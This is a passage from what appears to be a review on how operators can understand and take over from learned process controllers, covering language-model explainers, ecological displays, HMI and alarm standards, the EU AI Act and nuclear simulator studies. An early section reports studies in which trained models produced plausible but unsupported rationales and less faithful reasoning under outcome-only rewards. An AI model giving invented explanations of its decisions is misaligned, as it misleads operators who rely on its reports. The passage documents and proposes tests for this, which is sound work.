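Putting a language model in a control room also raises practical problems. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) points out that cloud models respond after a variable delay and require sending sensitive plant data off site. A small model on a local computer would avoid both problems, and choosing a tool may not need a large one. Yin and colleagues gave 1,000 requests to five models with four billion parameters or fewer, and the models identified the right scope 94.5% to 100% of the time. The models had only three options, though, and writing an accurate explanation is a much harder task.

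### Invented reasons

A language model can always produce a reason, even without evidence for it. Much of the recent research on this problem concerns models that explain their own answers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to apply a written policy on harmful content. Training led the models to produce plausible, well-structured rationales for the expected label, even when these had no basis in the policy.

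More accurate answers don't guarantee better reasons. When researchers rewarded a medical model only for correct results in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), its correctness score rose by 0.60, but the score for factual support in its reasoning fell by 0.43. The overall quality score still rose, so that score alone would not have revealed the decline. When the researchers also rewarded well-supported reasoning, factual support rose from 2.82 to 4.55 and correctness hardly changed. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly found that rewarding only the outcome made small models' reasoning less faithful even when their answers were correct. It adds that language models used as judges can make mistakes, which is also a concern for TalkToAgent's evaluator.

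None of these studies involved a plant, and a language model that explains a controller's moves is at an even greater disadvantage than the models they tested. Those models were describing their own decisions, whereas a model that explains a pump's move had no part in the decision, which a separate network made from six numbers. Even an honest model has only the information about that network that somebody computes and passes to it. Without those results, it can only describe why a sensible controller might have moved the pump.

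### What computed results can and cannot fix

Grounding means giving the model computed results to work from, so that it describes a calculation instead of guessing the controller's reason. The table compares grounding with the older approach and with an ungrounded model.

| | Rule trace | Grounded language model | Ungrounded language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reason comes from | The rules that ran | A calculation, plus the model's general knowledge | The model's general knowledge |
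| How it can be false about the controller | A fault in the program that prints the rules | A wrong calculation, the wrong tool or bad wording | The model makes up the reason |
| What is usually missing | Why the rule exists | A boundary between calculated and added text | Any link to the controller |
| How the user asks | A few commands and simple questions | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |

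Grounding makes some errors easy to catch. A program can check that every number in the answer appears in the results, that the answer names the right pump, and that "increase" matches a positive sign. These checks would work better if the model received the numbers instead of a picture of a chart. The program could also have flagged the phrase "right or left" in the pendulum example, because neither word appears in the rules.

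Words such as "because" and "in order to" are much harder to check. The sentence about correcting tank 2 contains the right pump, tank and number, but the calculation doesn't support its claim about purpose. Grounding also can't repair a bad calculation. If the surrogate rules fit poorly near a limit, the model will repeat their errors in fluent prose. As with attribution bars, a sentence that is true of the controller can still mislead if an instrument has failed.

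The errors also add up. Suppose the coordinator chooses the right tool 97.5% of the time, the calculation is right 95% of the time, and the wording matches the calculation 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is sound in

$$0.975\times0.95\times0.95\approx88\%$$

of cases. The last two figures are invented, and measuring the real ones would be a sensible next step for TalkToAgent.

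*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations by changing a factor in a question, then checking whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions that factor. Engineers could adapt this test by editing the results that the explainer receives. If they swap the values for $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the text still gives the original reason, the model is describing tanks in general rather than the calculation. They could also delete the results, in which case the explainer should state that no explanation is available, and a confident paragraph would be a clear failure.

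For a live screen, a template is probably safer than free text, because its fixed wording leaves no room for an invented purpose and stays the same on every shift. For example, the computer could run the policy twice, once with the real readings and once with tank 2 at its setpoint, and then fill in a fixed sentence: "Pump 1 is at 6.2 V. If tank 2 were at its setpoint, the controller would choose 5.6 V." MYCIN used templates in this way for rules, and a display with five tools would need only a few.

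The language model would still be useful for interpreting the operator's question. The computer prints its own version of the question before any answer appears, so the operator can see whether the model has misinterpreted it. Longer free-text reports would suit an engineer reviewing yesterday's upset, who has time to compare each sentence with the charts.

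## Can the controller be shown inside a picture of how the plant works?

Ecological interface design (EID) starts from the plant, unlike bars, rules and sentences, which describe the controller. It builds displays around the purposes and physical laws that limit what a person or computer can do with the equipment. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it to process control in the late 1980s. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), they wanted to help operators cope with complexity and with events that the designers of automated control systems hadn't anticipated. An operator who has to take over from a learned controller often faces both.

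Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, criticise the usual control-room screen, which has one indicator for each sensor. They compare using it to tying your shoes by typing commands to two robot arms while 15 gauges show the coordinates of the arms, the laces and the shoe. You could do it eventually, but you would have trouble noticing if a lace broke.

### From purpose to parts

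An EID project begins with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the plant at five levels. Moving up a level shows why something is there, and moving down shows how it is done. Vicente and Rasmussen's example is DURESS (dual reservoir system simulation), a simulated water process. Two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either of two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting a changing demand for water from both. The right-hand column applies the same levels to the four tanks.

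| Level | DURESS | Four tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Right temperatures, enough water | Two lower levels at their setpoints |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Balance of mass in each tank |
| Generalized function | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Pumping, splitting, storing and draining water |
| Physical function | Settings of valves, pumps and heaters | Settings of pumps and valves |
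| Physical form | Layout and appearance of the parts | Which tank is above which |

Most screens cover the top of this table and the bottom but leave out the balances in the middle. For one reservoir, the balance of mass and the definition of temperature are

$$\rho\frac{dV}{dt}=W_{in}-W_{out},\qquad T=\frac{E}{\rho\,c_p V}$$

where $V$ is the volume of water, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are the mass flows, $E$ is the stored heat, $\rho$ is the density and $c_p$ is the specific heat. Volume appears in both equations, so changing the volume can disturb the temperature, but heating the water doesn't change the volume. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 litres at 40°C. Adding 25 litres at 10°C cools it to 34°C. It is therefore easier to settle the volume first and the temperature second. In an earlier study of a similar system, most people worked this out only after 12 trials.

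The DURESS display draws the equations as shapes. The mass balance is a funnel, with the width of the top showing the inflow and the width of the bottom showing the outflow. If the top is wider, the volume should be rising, and the slope of the funnel's side shows how fast. A second funnel does the same for energy. Between them, a diagonal line converts stored heat into temperature, and its slope depends on the volume. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the operator looks for a problem with the water. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the problem is in the heat supply or the heat leaving the reservoir.

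### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen and Vicente (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, based the method on three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as dragging a valve marker until the side of the funnel is vertical, is practised and nearly automatic. In rule-based behaviour, the operator matches a familiar sign to a stored response. For example, no flow through an open valve means that the valve is blocked, so the operator switches to the other stream. In knowledge-based behaviour, the operator reasons about how the plant works when no rule fits. For example, if the volume is falling although the measured flows in and out are equal, the operator can work out that water must be escaping somewhere without a meter.

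The aim is to support all three without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. The display should still help during an unpredicted fault, because mass and energy are conserved during faults too. But it covers only the quantities its designer included. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that a fault can make some other property important, and that operators therefore have to trust the designer.

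### Where the controller goes

Vicente and Rasmussen explain that the classic hierarchy contains no "controlling agent" because it describes what the plant makes possible, not what anyone does with it. This is a serious omission if a learned controller makes most of the control moves.

Suppose a reservoir leaks 2 litres a minute and a controller holds the level by raising the inflow from 10 litres a minute to 12. An ordinary level gauge looks normal, but on the ecological display the top of the funnel is wider than the bottom although the volume is steady, so an alert operator can see that 2 litres a minute are missing. The funnel still doesn't show that the controller is compensating, or that its valve is almost fully open and can't compensate much longer.

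*Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010) begins with an accident in which the crew lacked information about the automation. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after its left radio altimeter failed and its autothrottle went into the wrong mode. The Dutch Safety Board found that only one indication, the word "RETARD", referred to that mode. The crew had no information linking the altimeter to the autothrottle, and even a perfect picture of the aircraft's physics would not have shown them that link.

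One proposal, tried on an automatic camera, is to give the automation its own abstraction hierarchy. The hierarchy showed which components the automation used and what each was for, and a separate chart of the decisions showed how the camera and the photographer shared the task. For a learned process controller, engineers could fill in the objectives at the top of the hierarchy and the sensors and computer at the bottom, but there would be a gap in the middle. A camera's designers chose the functions that belong there, such as focusing, but nobody assigned a function to each layer of a policy network.

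Amelink's solution is to divide control into nested levels and give each level a hierarchy. An attempt to fit an energy-based flight control system into one hierarchy had produced so many constraints that they obscured the energy principles. For a system of small drones, Amelink used levels that ranged from keeping one aircraft flying to carrying out missions with several. Automation at one level then becomes a tool for the level above, just as a flow loop is a tool for a learned controller that sets the loop's target. Amelink reports that the analysis helped the designers understand where the drone system's complexity came from, though it didn't reduce that complexity.

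Automation doesn't always take over these levels from the bottom up. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of satellite navigation, where the driver chooses the destination and turns the wheel while the device handles the levels in between. The paper suggests arranging the levels by time span instead. This suits a learned controller that acts every 20 seconds, slower than the loops that react within a second and faster than the production plan, which changes once a shift. According to the paper, nobody had yet designed an integrated ecological display that supports several time spans of vehicle control at once.

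*Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* applies control theory to the same problem. It sets out distinctions that designers should respect when they connect a person, the automation and the plant, and shows that displays in some nuclear plants ignore them. In control theory, a controller's command and the plant's response are different signals. Operators confused the two at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open. A light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

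The three proposals are compatible, but the control-theory approach is the most useful for deciding what to put on an operator's screen, because engineers can measure commands and responses directly. Nested levels help to group these signals. The separate hierarchy is probably best as a checklist for designers, particularly for listing the sensors the controller depends on.

### A display for the four tanks

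On an ecological display of the quadruple-tank process, each tank would have its own funnel. The display would then add four things about the controller:

- **Target:** a mark on each lower tank for the level the controller is trying to reach.
- **Authority:** which pumps it runs and the range of voltages it may choose.
- **Current move:** the voltage it requests, the voltage applied and the flow that results.
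- **Room left to the operator:** what a person could still do by taking over now.

Take the inverse response described earlier, in which the policy slows pump 1 and speeds up pump 2, and the level in tank 1 dips before it rises. During the dip, the funnels might show these flows, in cubic centimetres per second:

| | Flow in | Flow out | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 3 (upper) | 13 | 7 | +6 |
| Tank 1 (lower) | 11 | 14 | −3 |

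Tank 1 receives 4 directly from pump 1 and 7 from tank 3. The operator can see, without any calculation about the network, that water is building up above tank 1 and that the dip should be temporary.

The room left to the operator also comes from the balance of mass. If both tanks are 20 cm deep and have the same cross-section, stopping both pumps is certain to prevent an overflow in tank 1 as long as

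$$h_1+h_3\le 20\ \text{cm}$$

because even if tank 1 stopped draining, it could receive only the water already in tank 3. With 12 cm in tank 1 and 6 cm in tank 3, the operator can safely wait and watch. With 10 cm in tank 3, stopping the pumps might still be enough, but only a simulation could show whether tank 1 would drain fast enough. The sum doesn't depend on the policy or on its training simulator, so it stays correct even if both are wrong. It does depend on the two level sensors.

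The funnels need more information than the sum. Few plants would have a flow meter between two tanks, so the computer would have to calculate the drainage from the level above:

$$q_3=a_3\sqrt{2gh_3}$$

where $a_3$ is the area of the drain opening and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If dirt blocks half the opening, the display still shows 7 when only 3.5 is flowing. Tank 3 then gains 9.5 instead of 6, and tank 1 loses 6.5 instead of 3. Both levels move faster than their funnels indicate, and an operator who compares them could suspect the pipe that connects them. An operator who reads only the funnels would be misled.

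The display could also make takeover less abrupt. Vicente and Rasmussen suggested letting operators give commands at any level of the hierarchy, so they could ask for "3 more into tank 1" and leave a controller to work out the voltages. They warned that this is difficult when one piece of equipment affects several functions, as each pump does here. If engineers can make it work, an operator who distrusts the policy's choice of target wouldn't have to run both pumps by hand.

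### Six crews in a reactor simulator

Most of the evidence for EID comes from simulations in which people ran the plant themselves. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment on a later version of DURESS. People with the ecological display generally detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster than people with an ordinary piping diagram. Compensating for a fault is close to what an operator does after taking over from the controller. However, individuals differed substantially, and DURESS is far smaller than a real plant.

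*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a full-scale test of the method. Six licensed crews from a nuclear plant with a boiling-water reactor worked in a simulator of the same 1,200-megawatt design. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results are about the turbine operators.

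The experiment compared three displays. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams but added small trend charts and some graphics that combined several readings. The ecological one showed mass and energy balances, among other things, and operators used traditional screens for the equipment it didn't cover. Alarms were the same in all three conditions.

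Every crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures covered and three with faults that no procedure could resolve. In each scenario, the crew monitored for 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. A process expert watched and awarded up to three points for each action on a list prepared in advance. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the workload the operators reported.

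The ecological display helped only with monitoring before the first alarm, in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the three displays produced roughly equal scores. This pattern was statistically significant (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. Averaged over all situations, the choice of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

This is encouraging evidence that ecological displays help operators notice trouble early, which they must do before deciding to take over. The operators had about seven hours of training, which covered the ecological displays, while the traditional displays resembled the panels of their own plant. But the important comparison rests on only six scores per display. The adjustment for workload also complicates the comparison, because the newer displays seem to have reduced workload, and adjusted scores leave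 out any benefit from that reduction.

EID's theory had predicted that the ecological displays would also help after the alarm, but they did not. This weakens the case that the same display will improve takeover. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators were by then mostly carrying out decisions they had already made, which requires less reasoning. They also point out that the controls on the ecological screens were copies of the traditional ones. Both explanations are plausible, and designers could change the controls. Until somebody tests new controls, the best control-room evidence supports using ecological displays to detect problems but not to handle them.

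### Catching faulty advice

If an ecological display shows what is physically possible, people should be able to use it to check a computer's recommendations. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this with simulated air traffic. Their display marked the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another. A computer occasionally recommended a course change and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the person intervened.

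The 16 participants were students and staff, none of them professional air traffic controllers. All had the ecological display, but half could also click on a forbidden region to see which aircraft caused it, or point at an aircraft to see its region. In some runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

In complex traffic, significantly more people with the extra links identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error (p = 0.046). Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice, and both accepted a lot of it. Many participants had found that answering a recommendation quickly gave them manual control, so they pressed "accept" and then steered the aircraft their own way. Pressing "accept" is therefore weak evidence that they believed the advice.

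The links also seem to have made people more inclined to take control, because they could see more solutions than the one the computer offered. This could be a drawback in a plant, where there are usually several acceptable ways to hold a level. An operator who prefers a different way from the controller's doesn't necessarily have a good reason to override it.

Earlier experiments on process plants looked at faulty sensors, which mislead a learned controller as easily as a person. Reising and Sanderson (2004) found that people diagnosed failures best when they had an ecological display and the plant had plenty of instruments. Burns (2000) found that people detected faults fastest with a display that kept related information mostly apart, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. If the same is true of learned controllers, a plant may need both a simple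 alarm to attract attention and an integrated display for finding the cause.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown a learned process controller on an ecological display and tested it with operators. Some recent writing on AI agents recommends ecological interface design (EID) as a way for people to keep control of the agents, but doesn't test it.

### The plant or the algorithm?

Supporters of EID have a good case for showing the plant's constraints before the algorithm's reasoning. A mass balance still holds when the controller is wrong, whereas an accurate attribution may only explain a bad move. The balance also remains useful after the operator switches to manual, when the reasons for the policy's last move hardly matter. When engineers retrain the policy, they have to recompute and retest any surrogate rules, but the way the tanks fill and drain doesn't change.

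The case is weaker for deciding *when* to take over. An operator can see from the funnels that tank 1 is filling too fast, but not whether the policy is about to slow the pump. A rollout can show this, and a detector for unfamiliar states can partly show it. Both need information about the controller, and the Amsterdam crash shows how much can depend on knowing which sensor the automation uses.

Some plants are also much harder to draw than four tanks. Companies may turn to learning because nobody has a good model of the process. A distillation column still obeys mass and energy balances, but a purity that depends on dozens of trays can't be drawn as a funnel. A refinery unit with 108 variables would need many linked pictures, and somebody would have to do the analysis behind each one.

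The sensible design is a picture of the plant that also shows a few measured facts about the controller: its target, its authority, its request, the result and the sensors it relies on. Attributions and reward bars can go on a separate page for engineers. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since no experiment appears to have compared a plant picture with an explanation of the algorithm for the same learned controller.

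Even a good picture can't replace practice. In another Delft experiment, students trained for air traffic control with either an ecological display or instructions. Those with the display thought more about goals beyond the immediate task, but once the researchers removed it, the two groups' overall performance didn't differ significantly. Operators who are expected to take over a plant would still need to run it by hand from time to time, on a simulator if not on the real equipment.

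## How much explanation fits on an operator's screens?

A plant picture, a forecast and a list of active limits for one controller would fill most of a screen. Operators usually look after several units while talking to field staff, filling out work orders and checking laboratory results. Hollifield, in *How to Maximize Operator Effectiveness with a High-Performance HMI*, estimates that most operators already have well over a thousand numbers and status marks to watch, spread over dozens of screens. Explanations for a learned controller have to compete with all of these for the operator's attention.

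### Grey screens

High-performance HMI is a display style meant to make that load manageable. Hollifield, a consultant in the field, blames the older style on a lack of guidance. When computer screens replaced panels, engineers mostly copied the piping diagram and covered it with live numbers, so operators had to compare each number with a normal value they had memorised.

A high-performance display shows the value as a pointer on a scale, with the normal range shaded and the alarm and trip points marked, so the operator can see that a compressor's discharge temperature is unusually high before it sets off an alarm. Hollifield says an operator can check a whole bank of these gauges in a two-second glance. The background is grey and the equipment muted, because bright colours are only for abnormal conditions. Alarms have their own shape and text as well as a colour, and red never means simply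 that a pump is off.

Many explanation charts would break the colour rule. SHAP plots are usually red and blue, and one of the MPC tools described earlier colours every negative gain red. On an operator's screen, the red would look like an alarm. Grey bars to the left and right of a centre line, with plus and minus signs, would give the same information.

### What the standards ask for

The main American standard is the International Society of Automation (ISA)'s *Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems* (2015), known as ISA-101. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) derived IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), from it. ISA still sells the 2015 edition, but in August 2024 it began a project to adopt the IEC text, with modifications, as the new ISA-101.

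Both standards combine mandatory requirements with recommendations, and much of their content covers how a company manages its screens, including a written philosophy, a style guide, analysis of the operator's tasks, testing, training and control of changes. Wilkins, in *ISA-101.01, Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems*, recalls that the committee kept the "what" in the standard and moved the "how" into separate technical reports. A company that follows either standard must therefore still decide how much a learned controller may put on the screen. It should also treat a new explanation display as a change that needs testing and training.

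Myers and Wilkins (2015) report in *ISA-101* that the standard recommends no more than four levels of display. Level 1 is an overview of everything the operator controls, Level 2 covers one unit or major task, Level 3 gives the detail for a task, and Level 4 holds diagnostics and reference information.

Alarms have separate standards, currently ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which ISA has begun to revise, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Many plants also use EEMUA 191, a British industry guide now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

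The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) compared the IEC and EEMUA figures before the newest editions came out. In normal operation, the IEC standard allowed an average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and EEMUA recommended fewer. Both set the peak at fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. IChemE guidance gives an example of an alarm flood that starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods were still a significant problem in the process industries when Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested new alarm lists.

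### The simulator comparisons

Much of the evidence for these displays comes from a 2004 test at NOVA Chemicals' ethylene site in Joffre, Alberta. NOVA and the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a Honeywell-led group of companies and universities, paid for it. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes the two consoles in the test. On the ASM console, four upper screens showed an overview, while the lower screens showed a unit, a close-up of part of it and trends, all at once. The traditional console showed one window per screen, and operators had to call up trends separately.

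Each group worked on a training simulator of its own plant and faced matching faults. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Errington, Chemical Processing, 2006) gives the group sizes.

| | Traditional (10 operators) | ASM (11 operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Solved the problem | 70% | 96% |
| Average time | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

These differences are large, and the one in time is statistically significant, although the published statistic, F(1,19) = 11.689, gives p ≈ 0.003, not the paper's "p < .001". But the groups came from different plants, so their equipment and training differed as well as their screens. Both sponsors had also helped develop the better-performing interface. The times cover only four of the nine scenarios each operator worked through. The estimated saving of $800,000 a year came from a simulation based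 on past incidents, not from measured savings.

Errington and colleagues name the simultaneous views and built-in trends as the key differences between the consoles, so the test isn't evidence for a grey background either. The case for grey rests partly on NASA research, according to Ian Nimmo, a former ASM programme director quoted in Automation World's *The Great Graphics Debate*.

*Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009), from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, avoided the problem of unequal groups by having eight operators at a coal-fired plant in Nebraska use both the old and the new graphics in four simulated scenarios. EPRI reports that the new graphics significantly helped them recognise and deal with abnormal situations. However, PAS, the company that ran the study, had published the handbook whose principles it was testing, and Hollifield was one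 of the investigators.

One of the scenarios was a runback, a rapid cut to about half power. Operators had trained for a decade to do this using a dozen screens, some of which they needed only to adjust a single item. For the test, the team put all the controls and trends on two screens, and Hollifield reports that these were far superior. The gain probably came more from having everything in one place than from the colours.

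*Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1* (Vargas, 2015) compared three overview designs by members of the ASM Consortium. Forty-eight experienced operators had to spot process deviations while doing a second task. They performed best overall with a display that left normal variables blank and marked each abnormal one with a coloured tag, placed further from the centre line for larger deviations. A display that used a different shape for each kind of gauge led to the slowest responses and the highest workload, but showed some benefit for awareness of the plant's state. These results support keeping the overview sparse and putting material that takes longer to understand on another screen.

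### A budget for four units

Suppose one operator oversees four units, each run by a learned controller with 20 measurements, four objectives and six important controlled variables. A display with a bar for each measurement, a bar for each objective and a forecast for each variable would have 30 moving items per controller, or 120 in all. The budget below puts only 12 on the overview.

| Level | What it shows for each controller | Space | How soon the operator may have to act |
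|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | Who is in charge, whether the controller is working normally, and the most pressing limit | One line with three items | Within a minute or two |
| 2. Unit | Forecasts with limits and uncertainty bands; the target, requested move and applied move | Six small trends and a row of values | Within several minutes |
| 3. On demand | Attributions, reward bars and what-if queries | One page, closed by default | No immediate deadline |
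| 4. Engineering | Detector charts, surrogate rules and error rates of the explanations | None on the operator's main screens | Hours or days |

The status mark has to be on the overview because an operator who doesn't know that a controller has dropped out may leave the valves unattended. The mark for a clamp or a switch to fallback should also last beyond the shift. Errington and colleagues recall that operators of old panel boards pulled a controller partly out of the panel to mark an unusual mode, which helped them remember to tell the next crew.

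Limits belong on the overview because the cause of a move may be in another part of the plant, as with the feed cut at the Burnaby refinery. But an optimised plant always has many active limits, so the overview should show only the most pressing one. It should colour that limit only if the plant has crossed it or the controller has no moves left to prevent a crossing. For a learned controller with a safety filter, the most pressing limit would be the one the filter is enforcing. Without a filter, it can only be the one with the smallest measured margin.

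Forecasts are better suited to the unit screen because they take longer to read and an operator who acts on one will need that unit's controls. Myers and Wilkins would also allow predictions of near-future performance on an overview. The best candidate is the time, described earlier, until the process reaches its first limit after a switch to manual. The overview could show this time only when it is shorter than the operator would need to respond.

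Operators need a few quiet minutes to use attributions, reward bars or what-if queries. The detector charts and surrogate rules are for engineers, who may spend days deciding whether to retrain a controller. The operator needs only the result, shown as the status mark on the overview. No experiment has tested this allocation, which applies general evidence about screens to explanations that plant operators have hardly used.

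### Explanations that won't keep still

High-performance screens work partly because they change little when the plant is running well. A policy that acts every 20 seconds produces a new explanation three times a minute, so four such policies would update the screen 12 times a minute.

The computer could redraw a bar only when its value has changed by a set amount, but it must measure that change from the value on the screen, not from the previous calculation. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the value rises by 1 point a minute. The bar would never move if the computer compared each value with the previous minute's, because the change would always be too small. If the computer used the displayed value instead, the bar would move every five minutes and the operator could see the drift.

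The bars should also stay in a fixed order, because sorting them by size would make rows swap places. The safety filter's mark should stay on for a few minutes after the last correction, because it would otherwise flicker when the filter intervenes at every second step. These rules make the display slightly out of date, which is acceptable for an explanation but not for a measurement or a limit.

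### Warnings and alarms

IEC 63303 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. An "outside training data" warning is therefore an alarm only if the operator has to act on it. If the operator only needs to watch more closely, a silent change in the status mark is enough. If the operator must take over the valves, the warning belongs in the alarm system, with a priority and a written response, and it counts towards the alarm rate.

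A detector with 14 false warnings a day, as in the earlier example, would use up about a tenth of the 144 daily alarms, and four detectors would use up about 40%. During an upset that spreads between units, all four might go off together and use up four of the nine alarms that the guidance allows in ten minutes. A single grouped alarm that lists the affected controllers would be better.

### When there is no time to read

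An operator who gets ten alarms in ten minutes has a minute for each. The simplified hydrogen-network simulation described earlier took 40 seconds to run, not counting the time needed to read the result. Busy operators also tend to stop opening extra screens, so they can miss information that is only a few clicks away. Hollifield reports that on-demand trends work poorly in practice and recommends permanent ones. This is an argument against putting what-if queries on a page that the operator has to open.

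The screens from the simulator tests suggest two ways around the problem. At Joffre, selecting any variable immediately brought up its details and its trend side by side, with no further steps. Selecting a learned controller could bring up its forecast and active limits in the same way. The Nebraska runback screens suggest that engineers should also prepare a takeover screen for each controller, with everything needed for that one task:

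- the outputs that will hold when the operator switches to manual;
- the limits, and the time until the plant reaches the first one;
- anything still on its way through the plant, such as water in an upper tank;
- the last settings at which people ran the unit steadily by hand;
- the controls themselves.

The computer would update the predictions in the background, so the operator wouldn't have to type a query. This screen doesn't need attributions or reward bars.

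### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require transparency and human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk systems are those used as safety components in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and petrochemical plants are not on that list.

Even in a listed sector, many process controllers probably don't count as high-risk under the Act. Its introductory text describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned safety filter that protects a district-heating network from excess pressure might fit that description, but a policy that runs the network to save energy doesn't fit it well. The boundary is uncertain because the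 definition adopted in 2024 also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The Act separately covers safety components of some regulated products, including pressure equipment that needs an outside safety assessment, so a controller in a refinery could still be high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

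Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known circumstances that could create risks, and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output. The article doesn't clearly require a live explanation on the operator's screen, and a good manual might meet much of the requirement.

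Article 14 is closer to the operator's job. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or ignore that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A process controller halts safely only if a fallback controller or a prepared operator can then keep the plant within its limits, so a button that only switches off the policy may not be enough.

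## Do explanation displays improve takeover, or mainly confidence?

Articles 13 and 14 are based on the assumption that people who can interpret a system will be better at overriding it. An experiment could test this for a learned plant controller, but the participants would need to be trained operators, because a student who learned the plant an hour ago has neither their habits nor their skill at manual control. The controller would have to make some errors that force the operators to take over under time pressure, and the researchers would then measure how the plant behaved. A control group would need the same screens without the explanation, since an improvement might otherwise come from a better trend chart, as with Goillau's reactor operators. The researchers would also need to measure performance, understanding, confidence and reliance separately.

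Nobody seems to have published such a test of a learned plant controller. The literature is scattered across several fields and companies may have run tests privately, so one may exist. The evidence comes from experiments that meet some of these conditions. The closest ones took place in simulated nuclear control rooms.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews ran full-scope simulators of nuclear plants. In the first two, the automation consisted of many small devices, each attached to some part of the plant, such as interlocks, controllers, and programs that switched groups of components on or off in a fixed order. The researchers showed what these devices were doing beside the components on the ordinary displays. They also added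 dedicated displays for the controllers and programs, and spoken and written messages about the automation's activity.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that with the extra information, the crews responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also found the work less complex. Because most of these results measure what the crews did rather than how they felt about the display, this is the strongest evidence that showing what automation is doing can help in a control room.

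The evidence on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, is weaker. Awareness rose in the second experiment, when the messages gave the reason for a failure as well as naming the failed equipment. But operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, and Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that this questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness instead. The rise may therefore only be a rise in confidence, although the crews' faster responses are evidence of better performance.

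In the third experiment, a single automatic agent carried out procedures for the whole plant during a cold start-up, while operators watched and stepped in when something interrupted it. Some operators had extra displays showing the current step, upcoming actions, the agent's history and any alerts. The others had to work out what the agent was doing from the process readings. The extra displays made no difference to goal achievement, awareness or workload, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked less of the plant's information. This is a bad result for takeover, because an operator who misses a deviation won't take over in time.

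The researchers changed both the type of automation and where its information appeared, so their results don't establish that transparency works for simple devices and fails for agents. Information about the agent was on separate screens, whereas much of the information about the small devices was next to the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have been able to monitor the process and the agent at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. Engineers could address this by putting a learned controller's target and requested move beside the valve instead of on a separate screen.

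A policy that sets two valves, like the one at Yokkaichi, seems more like the small devices than the agent. The coordinated controllers at Fadhili are more like the agent. Neither comparison is exact, because a nuclear operator can learn the rule an interlock follows but not the rule a policy network follows.

### Does more automation make takeover worse?

Many human-factors researchers expect that the more a machine does, the better routine performance becomes and the worse people cope when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder. Explanation displays are partly meant to remedy this problem.

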